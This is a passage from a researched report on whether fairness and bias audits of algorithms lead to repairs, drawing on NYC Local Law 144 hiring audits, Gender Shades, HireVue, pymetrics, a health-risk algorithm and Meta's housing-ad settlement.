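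Park and colleagues then showed the combined results to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. Besides a list of failures, the practitioners wanted to know which parts of the system the auditors had covered and how they had found each problem. They also wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked. They regarded the auditing agents as systems that somebody would have to maintain and evaluate, so a company that buys an automated tester may also need a way to test it.

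Developers of such products also have to worry about representational harms, meaning output that stereotypes or demeans a group. The interview study *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) looked at practitioners' difficulties with publicly available instruments for measuring these harms, but did not test whether better instruments would improve products.

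### Why a product team might act differently

The tasks were too short to show how regular use changes the way people work with a toolkit. Balayn and colleagues' interviews lasted one or two hours, and Kaur and colleagues' survey took 44 minutes on average. People who use a toolkit every week might learn to avoid newcomers' mistakes, in which case these studies understate what the software can do. They might also stop paying attention to it, as people do with alarms that go off too often.

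The participants also had no product to release. The data scientists who rated a model as ready for deployment would not be held responsible for it, and nobody was pressing them to approve it. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, the incentives favoured fairness, because correcting the skewed data could raise a student's grade. At work, rewards often depend on meeting a launch date or on accuracy for existing customers. The experiment's result for written advice may therefore be optimistic. Most programmers ignored the advice even though following it could have raised their grade, so programmers with a deadline seem unlikely to do better.

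The studies also had no buyer. The researchers chose the software, provided it free and told people to use it, so there was no vendor's support team and no manager who wanted a reassuring report. There was also no customer for the finished model. Balayn and colleagues' participants often said that they could make a harm visible, but that whoever had requested the model would decide whether to deploy it. An outside customer could also encourage testing. In Deng and colleagues' survey, 22 of 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Because researchers in the laboratory studies told participants to use the tools, those studies cannot show how often such demand exists.

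Most importantly, none of these studies measured a system in use. Deng and colleagues and Balayn and colleagues studied how people worked and did not score the models for fairness. Cowgill and colleagues did compare each algorithm's predictions with real test scores, but no employer used those predictions to hire or reject anyone. A live system may assess different people from those in the test sample, and staff may override its recommendations.

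A stronger experiment would randomly assign a toolkit among companies about to release similar products, let them work with their usual deadlines and customers, and measure the decisions real applicants received a year later. It would be expensive, and companies would have to let outsiders see results that might embarrass them. But such research is possible, as economists showed when they ran a randomised trial of pollution auditors and measured what factories emitted.

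## Public records of mandatory bias audits

The developers in those experiments worked on invented tasks, and no employer used their models. New York City's Local Law 144 has produced records from real employers. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate such audits for commercial systems.

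### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give candidates a score, ranking or other simple output. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, limited that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, noted before the law took effect that employers could apparently use a tool in any other way without an audit.

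The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. The law applies to a firm that gives a vendor's score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each, but not to a firm that buys the same product and gives all three equal weight.

An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor, who cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. The vendor has no duties under the law, mainly because few vendors are in the city's jurisdiction. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool scores candidates instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability.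 DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and requires a count of the people whose category is unknown.

The median may be far from the employer's cut-off, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median. The published impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 from Group A and five from Group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33. The rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

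The employer must then post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer that has not met these conditions may not use the tool in the city. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

However, the law sets no minimum impact ratio, and an employer with a poor result does not have to repair the tool or stop using it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied, though it may face a claim under other anti-discrimination laws. Of the five steps from purchase to benefit, the law requires measurement and reporting but leaves the decision and the repair to the employer. The next year's audit could serve as a re-test if it used the same method on new applicants.

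### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The data don't show how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer with no report may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may still be looking for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have an audit that it chose not to publish, or that it posted somewhere the students did not look. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of these employers had to comply, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".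 When they wrote to the employers to check, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them, which may be true but cannot be verified by anyone outside those companies.

The 5 per cent figure could also be too low or too high. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had published audits, which would raise the rate. Many of the other employers on the list had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the figure may not hold for employers that offer other kinds of work.

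Employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff in a federal discrimination case, which could cost the employer much more than a fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The fine could be larger, because the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. That employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer their questions.

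### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. Employers and vendors had posted the reports, and only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies were represented. They identified 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 per cent of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16 per cent.

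In the larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, who had only 13 distinct reports, found that nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can be spread across many audits. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some of their low ratios may be due to chance in small groups.

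The true ratios could be quite different, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 people known to be in Group A and 45 of 100 known to be in Group B, so the ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Another 50 people did not state their group. If they all belonged to Group B and the tool rejected them all, Group B's selection rate would be 45 / 150 = 0.3 and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 95 / 150 = 0.63 and the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

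Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This assumes that the missing people all belong to a single group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing people were divided among groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Even at 28 per cent, a reported ratio of 0.9 is hard to rely on.

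An employer's report may also contain little information about that employer. Auditors may pool data from several users of the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Some reports from different employers had identical results. The rules also allow test data when an auditor has too little real data, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. One of these audits used a random-number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants, so its results could not show how the tool treats real ones.

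It is hard to tell from successive reports whether tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the 13 appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's report, so they could not have shown the effect of a repair. The reports also usually left out the version of the tool that the auditor had tested, so a higher ratio could reflect a repair or just a different pool of applicants. Some employers and auditors replaced the earlier report with the new one at the same web address.

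### What auditors saw

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. The arithmetic is simple, but their main difficulty was getting the data. The employer has to provide an audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process.

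Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors reported that some people in the industry guess applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client with no data on gender had assumed that half of its applicants were women.

The interviews give some evidence that audits affect what happens inside companies. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, saying that they first insisted the data must be wrong, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Besides auditing, five interviewees offered guidance on reducing bias. Two others said that advisory work was more lucrative than auditing, which an employer may need only once a year. Such advice could lead to fixes, but selling it could also make an auditor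 reluctant to upset a client. Two interviewees pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

These are the recollections of people who sell audits and advice, and the paper does not describe any specific tool that a vendor fixed. Groves and colleagues found no sign that outcomes for candidates were an important consideration in the audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where Groves works, concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing ecosystem that improved fairness in hiring. The interviews support the conclusion about the auditing ecosystem, but they cannot show whether hiring became fairer, because nobody measured that.

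### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt describe the report in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

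DCWP relied mostly on complaints, but complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

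The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. When judging possible violations, DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

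The 32 companies came from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they were among the employers that had made the most visible efforts to comply. The Comptroller's re-check therefore shows that DCWP missed problems in published audits, but it cannot be used to estimate how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it agreed to improve its reviews and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violators nobody had reported, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The changes should produce better documents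 but would do less for applicants, because even a perfectly enforced Local Law 144 would let an employer keep using a tool with a low ratio.

### Repairs before publication

The strongest evidence of changed behaviour is that some employers stopped using the tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs based in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers in the city were avoiding them altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools changes how applicants are treated, but not necessarily for the better, because people presumably do the screening instead and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

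Defenders of the law can argue that the public can't see its main benefits. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers stop, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tool. An employer might see a ratio of 0.6 in a draft audit, persuade the vendor to fix the model, and publish only the later ratio of 0.9, so the public wouldn't know that the audit had led to the fix.

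Withholding bad results would leave a public record very similar to the one left by improving the tools. Imagine 100 covered tools, of which 40 have a ratio of 0.9 and 60 have a ratio of 0.7. If audits led vendors to raise all 60 to 0.9, the public would see 100 reports, all showing 0.9. If employers withheld the 60 bad results, the public would see 40 reports, all showing 0.9. Only the number of reports would differ, and nobody knows how many to expect because employers decide whether they are covered.

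About half of the published audits include a ratio below 0.8, so the record fits neither extreme. Some employers evidently publish poor results without fixing them first. Auditors have said directly that clients withheld reports, but have said much less about specific repairs. Withholding is therefore the better supported of the two explanations for the high ratios, although auditors who sign non-disclosure agreements may be unable to discuss repairs.

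Auditors' files could settle much of this. For every audit an employer commissioned, published or not, a researcher would need the first ratio the auditor calculated, the version of the tool, a description of any change, and the ratio for people who applied after the change. The researcher would also need a comparison group. It would be better to compare vendors that had many New York customers before the law with vendors that had few than to compare one vendor's customers inside and outside New York, because a vendor that repairs a shared model probably repairs it for everyone.

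A regulator could obtain such files more easily than an academic. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Those conducting the study could ask for the files, although its stated subject is employees, not rejected applicants.

### A standard for DNA software

Better rules for auditors would help only if they required the right things. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines this problem in American crime laboratories, which use software to interpret samples that may contain several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits two explanations, such as that a suspect contributed to the sample or that a stranger did. Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements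 for those tests. The researchers treat the tests as audits, although the laboratories are responsible for them and the software's developer seems to have done at least part of the work in some.

The researchers compared the standard with five test reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix, and found that all five could be read as compliant. Yet the standard's stated purpose is to establish the software's limits, and none of the laboratories used the errors it observed to rule out any type of sample. Maryland's laboratory reported false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The standard permits this because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong inputs, but not to decide in advance how many errors are too many.

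The tests could also leave out errors made by the analyst using the software. Analysts have to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can produce a wrong answer. In one New York test, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories avoided the problem by giving the software the true number, which analysts would not know in a real case. Hiring audits that use the median score are similar, because they also measure the software under conditions that may not match its real use.

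The researchers chose the most lenient reading of each requirement, so an official assessor might be stricter. Three of the reports were written before the standard existed, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. At least 91 American laboratories use STRmix, so the five reports may not be typical. But the study shows how little the standard's wording requires, which matters because judges rely on it.

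In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with standards, including one from the body behind ASB 018, in favour of admitting its results. In two other federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits the laboratories had set through their own tests. Those tests changed how the software's output was used because they showed where it stopped being reliable. A laboratory that sets no such limits may find it easier to get its evidence admitted.

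## Products tested again after an audit

Readers of New York's audit reports can rarely tell whether a repair worked, because finding out requires testing the same product again. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) is the best-known study that did this, although the products it tested are long out of date.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies people in photographs as men or women. Each company sold its software as an online service that developers could build into their own applications. The researchers used these services as any developer would, so they did not need the companies' cooperation.

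The test photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, were 44.6 per cent women and 46.4 per cent people with darker skin. Some standard collections at the time had as few as 22.5 per cent women or 5.4 per cent darker-skinned people. A product can fail badly on a group that small and still have a good average score.

The *Gender Shades* researchers sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the results on 9 February 2018, and the published study named all three companies. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its product, and Microsoft and Megvii each took about 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018.

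| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Fall by August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 7.7 points | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 5.7 points | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 8.3 points | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. For lighter-skinned men, who had little room to improve, they fell by at most 0.3 points. Most of the improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group that the first study had highlighted, but they still had the highest error rate in all three products. The companies did not have the test photographs, so they could not have trained their software on them.

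The speed and pattern of the changes make it likely that the audit contributed. Estimating how much would require knowing how results changed at similar companies that the first study had not named. Raji and Buolamwini tested two such companies, Amazon and Kairos, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.37 and 22.50 per cent. Both rates are much worse than Microsoft's and Megvii's new results, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017. If Amazon's rate had been about 31 per cent then too, the comparison would suggest that naming companies made a big difference. If it had been 50 per cent, Amazon would have improved by about 19 points without being named, more than the least improved of the three named companies.

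The two companies that the original study did not name were also unusual. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had publicly engaged with that study, and Amazon after reports that police were using its face recognition. So Kairos, at least, knew about the criticism. The follow-up study also cannot separate the effects of publicity and the private warning, since all three named companies received both. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several rivals at once encouraged each to keep up with the others. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with companies named alone.

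Unlike most fairness research, this test covered products on sale to customers, including the new versions. It did not measure what happened to the people whose faces the software analysed. An application might use blurry security footage instead of clear portraits, or combine the software's result with other information. Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from identifying a suspect, so a better score at guessing gender does not show that police made fewer mistakes.

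The error rate left out photographs in which the software found no face. Suppose a product classifies photographs of 100 darker-skinned women and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If a new version gets the same 70 right but finds no face in 20 of the others, its error rate falls from 30 per cent to 10 / 80 = 12.5 per cent, although it gets no more photographs right. This may not have happened here, but a buyer should ask how many faces a product fails to detect.

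### HireVue's commissioned review

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded video interviews and games. In January 2021 it published an audit it had commissioned and announced that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. The audit does not appear to have led to that change. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company dropped the feature in March 2020. ORCAA, a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, did the audit in April and May.

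ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) also reports that, before the audit, HireVue had stopped building facial features into new models and was removing them from existing ones at their annual reviews. HireVue's own announcement, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), attributes the decision to internal research, saying that software for analysing language had improved so much that visual data no longer added significant predictive power. Growing public concern about such software may also have made a feature of little value easier to give up. HireVue describes the decision as separate from the audit, though a company expecting an audit might make such changes in advance.

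The audit covered one use of one type of product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, and not the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict performance in a particular job. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case and warned that the case was not necessarily representative of the business. Zuloaga nevertheless called the audited assessment "representative", and quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

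ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then agreed on lists of tasks with the company. The report gives the status of 20 tasks. Six had been completed or begun before the audit, four had been completed since, five were in progress and five were only planned. HireVue's main protections against bias, including its tests for low impact ratios, were among the six that predated the audit.

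The audit's clearest effect was on how HireVue scored very short answers. The company's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score, usually because they contained too little speech to analyse. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human.

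It is unclear whether this helped candidates, because a human reviewer might have been more or less generous than an algorithm to someone who said "I don't know". ORCAA's report gives the effect on referrals to human reviewers, but not on who reached the next stage of hiring. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's account of the status of the tasks without checking that the company had carried them out. The audit appears to have changed how the product worked, but the public evidence does not include a re-test. Any benefit would also have been limited at first, since Fortune (2021) reported that only about 20 per cent of HireVue's customers used its predictive scoring.

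### The pymetrics audit and what applicants met

Another hiring company, pymetrics, gave its auditors much more access. Its customers ask applicants to play online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. Software then recommends the applicants whose play resembles that of the employer's successful staff. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's source code in summer 2020.

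Under their contract, pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the audit. The company could not edit the report or stop its publication, but it had 30 days to begin fixing any problem before the researchers disclosed it. The researchers were paid in full before they delivered their findings, and they did not tell the company beforehand which tests they would run. They later published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted report. Four of the academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but according to the paper, they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

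These are good protections against a client who wants to suppress bad news, but they did not let the auditors choose their questions freely. The two sides agreed that the audit would test whether pymetrics correctly applied the four-fifths rule before releasing a model, and would not question the rule itself. They also excluded combined groups such as Black women. The researchers did not investigate whether the games predicted job performance or audit the company's annual checks on models already in use.

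The testing was thorough within those limits. The auditors fed the software manipulated data about an employer's staff and could not get a biased model past its checks. They found that an employee could upload a model without testing it, but pymetrics also required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which they considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, and the paper describes no repairs resulting from the audit.

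pymetrics tested each new model on a large reference group drawn from people who had played its games before. The auditors, Wilson and colleagues, noted that this could be a weakness because the applicants for a particular job might differ from that group. They thought the annual checks would be a reasonable way to catch such problems, but the audit did not cover those checks.

Six years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined pymetrics' recommendations for real applicants. It covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics provided the data but could not edit or veto the research.

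Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which looked acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately, because American guidelines on discrimination apply to individual jobs. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to put down to chance. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black candidates. The equivalent figures for Asian applicants were 5.3 per cent of positions and about 15 per cent of applications.

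Combining positions can hide disparities within each one. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. The software recommends 60 from Group A and 40 from Group B for the first job, and the reverse for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but each group has 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the combined ratio is 1.0. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's official example of a bias audit also appears to combine data from several employers.

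If every racial group had been recommended for the affected positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have been recommended. The true numbers may be higher, because most applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions with too few who did. A recommendation was not a job offer, and Bommasani and colleagues do not know how employers used the recommendations or how well applicants would have done the work.

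Northeastern's researchers checked whether new models passed a test on a reference group. The study shows that applicants could learn little from a pass, because a model could pass and still do badly with the people who applied for a particular job. It does not show that the researchers made a mistake. It is also not a before-and-after test of the audit, because the published results combine applications from before and after summer 2020. pymetrics told the auditors that it replaced any model that failed its annual check, so the most useful next step would be to find out how long the models with low ratios remained in use.

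There has been at least one other audit. In June 2023, after the hiring-software company Harver acquired pymetrics, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) gave an opinion on the company's own assertions about its bias testing. It did not repeat the 2020 audit or measure each position. Harver did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked about Bommasani and colleagues' findings.

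### A fix for a health-risk algorithm

In the hiring audits, the companies knew from the start that somebody was examining their products. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished their analysis. At the hospital they studied, patients scoring in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others scoring above the 55th percentile.

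The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the score needed to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and did not use race. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

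The algorithm looked fair by the developer's own measure because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995, respectively, at the median score). An auditor hired to check only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would probably have passed it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by checking whether patients with the same score were equally ill.

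When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the algorithm's design and input data but training it to predict a combination of health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

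This is strong evidence that the repair was possible, and it is more convincing than a result from one hospital because the developer replicated it. However, the 84 per cent figure comes from a test on stored records. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the developer were still working on a better version, without payment, and including it in a future release was only a "goal". By then, the decision to repair had been made and a laboratory test had succeeded, but the live product had not been changed.

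Even a release would not by itself have determined which patients were enrolled, because hospitals would have had to adopt the new version and doctors would still have chosen many of the patients. In the original data, 19.2 per cent of enrolled patients were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, so the doctors' choices corrected very little of the bias.

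### Why the results differed

| | Who chose the questions | Relationship with the company | What became public | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Researchers | Independent | Named results, twice | Lower error in products on sale |
| HireVue | Company and auditor | Paid by the company | Auditor's summary | Company's account of completed tasks |
| pymetrics | Company and auditor, by contract | Paid by the company, with a right to publish | Contract, report and paper | No repair described; later data show low ratios for some positions |
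| Health-risk algorithm | Researchers | Independent, then an unpaid collaboration | Paper that does not name the developer | Successful test on stored records |

The two independent studies led to larger documented improvements than the two paid audits, but they also found larger problems, which left more to fix. Both hiring companies already tested for bias before their auditors arrived. All four cases are well known, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary audit leads to a fix.

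Public naming may well have hurried the face-analysis companies, but the health algorithm's developer began working on a fix before the study appeared, and the study did not name the developer. Payment restricted Northeastern's researchers less than the agreement about what they would examine, since they were free to publish a damning report. A buyer reading an audit should probably check its scope before asking who paid for it.

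The cases also differ in how easily an outsider could repeat the test. Anyone with suitable photographs and a developer's account could re-test the face-analysis products. Testing a hiring or hospital algorithm in use requires private records, which the company can refuse to provide. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily. A customer could instead require a re-test on live decisions in the purchase contract. Legal settlements can also require outside checks, as one did for Meta's housing advertisements.

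## Outside reviewers appointed under legal settlements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that the company's software discriminated when choosing which Facebook users saw housing ads. Meta denied this, but a court approved a settlement within a week. Meta agreed to build a system that would even out who saw the ads, to meet numerical targets, and to let an outside reviewer check its results every four months. Independent researchers later tested the live product, so this is a rare case in which a paid reviewer's findings can be compared with an experiment.

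According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time. That was trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the required changes to the product mattered much more.

The alleged discrimination arose after an advertiser had chosen its audience. A landlord might ask Meta to show an ad to every adult within 15 miles of a city, but Meta's software would then predict which of them were most likely to respond. When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said these predictions drew on information about users' sex and race. The people who saw an ad could therefore differ from those eligible to see it, even if the landlord did not want to exclude anyone.

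### How the system works

Meta calls its remedy the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. Each time Meta displays an ad to someone counts as one impression. The system compares two ratios for each group of users:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the impressions, for any ad, that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days.
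- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions for the ad in question.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios, ignoring minus signs:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the people eligible to see an ad for a flat received 10,000 impressions last month, 5,500 to women and 4,500 to men. The eligible ratios are 0.55 and 0.45. Meta then displays the ad 2,000 times, 1,400 to women and 600 to men, so the delivery ratios are 0.70 and 0.30. The variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15 per cent. Meta would have to move 15 per cent of the ad's impressions, or 300, from women to men to match the eligible ratios.

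The baseline reflects how many ads people see, so heavy Facebook users count for more than occasional ones. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not store their race, so it uses surnames and local census data to estimate which of four groups they belong to: White, Hispanic, African American or other. It adds random noise to the counts by race to make it harder to work out an individual's estimated race from the totals.

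When the variance is too high, the system changes what the advertiser bids. Ads compete in an automated auction for each chance to appear, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. For example, an ad with a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02 would have a total value of 0.12 (2 × 0.05 + 0.02) and lose to a rival worth 0.13. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 would raise the total to 0.15, and the ad would win. A machine-learning model decides whether to adjust a bid up or down, based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user that does not include their race or sex. Advertisers set a budget and Meta bids for them, so they never see these adjustments or what they cost.

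### The targets and the reviewer's checks

Meta and the Justice Department agreed targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no more than 5 or 10 per cent. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed at the final level. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) gives the results for the first four months, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. Guidehouse is the consulting firm that acts as reviewer. These are the figures for ads with at least 300 impressions:

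| | Target, early 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also exceeded the four separate targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. In the later period, for example, 85.5 per cent of these ads had a variance by race of no more than 10 per cent, against a target of 81.0 per cent.

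The results appear to improve steadily, but the figures for 2023 are not quite comparable with those from 2024 onward. In 2023 Meta counted only ads that began and ended within the same four-month period, but from 2024 it counted every ad that ended in the period. There are no published figures from before the system started in January 2023, so the table cannot show how much difference the system made.

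Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every housing ad covered by the targets and then the coverage. Its figures matched Meta's exactly on all eight measures in both periods. Guidehouse started from Meta's own totals of impressions by group for each ad, so the match shows only that Meta's calculations were correct. If Meta had wrongly recorded 1,400 impressions to women as 1,100, both would have calculated the same wrong variance.

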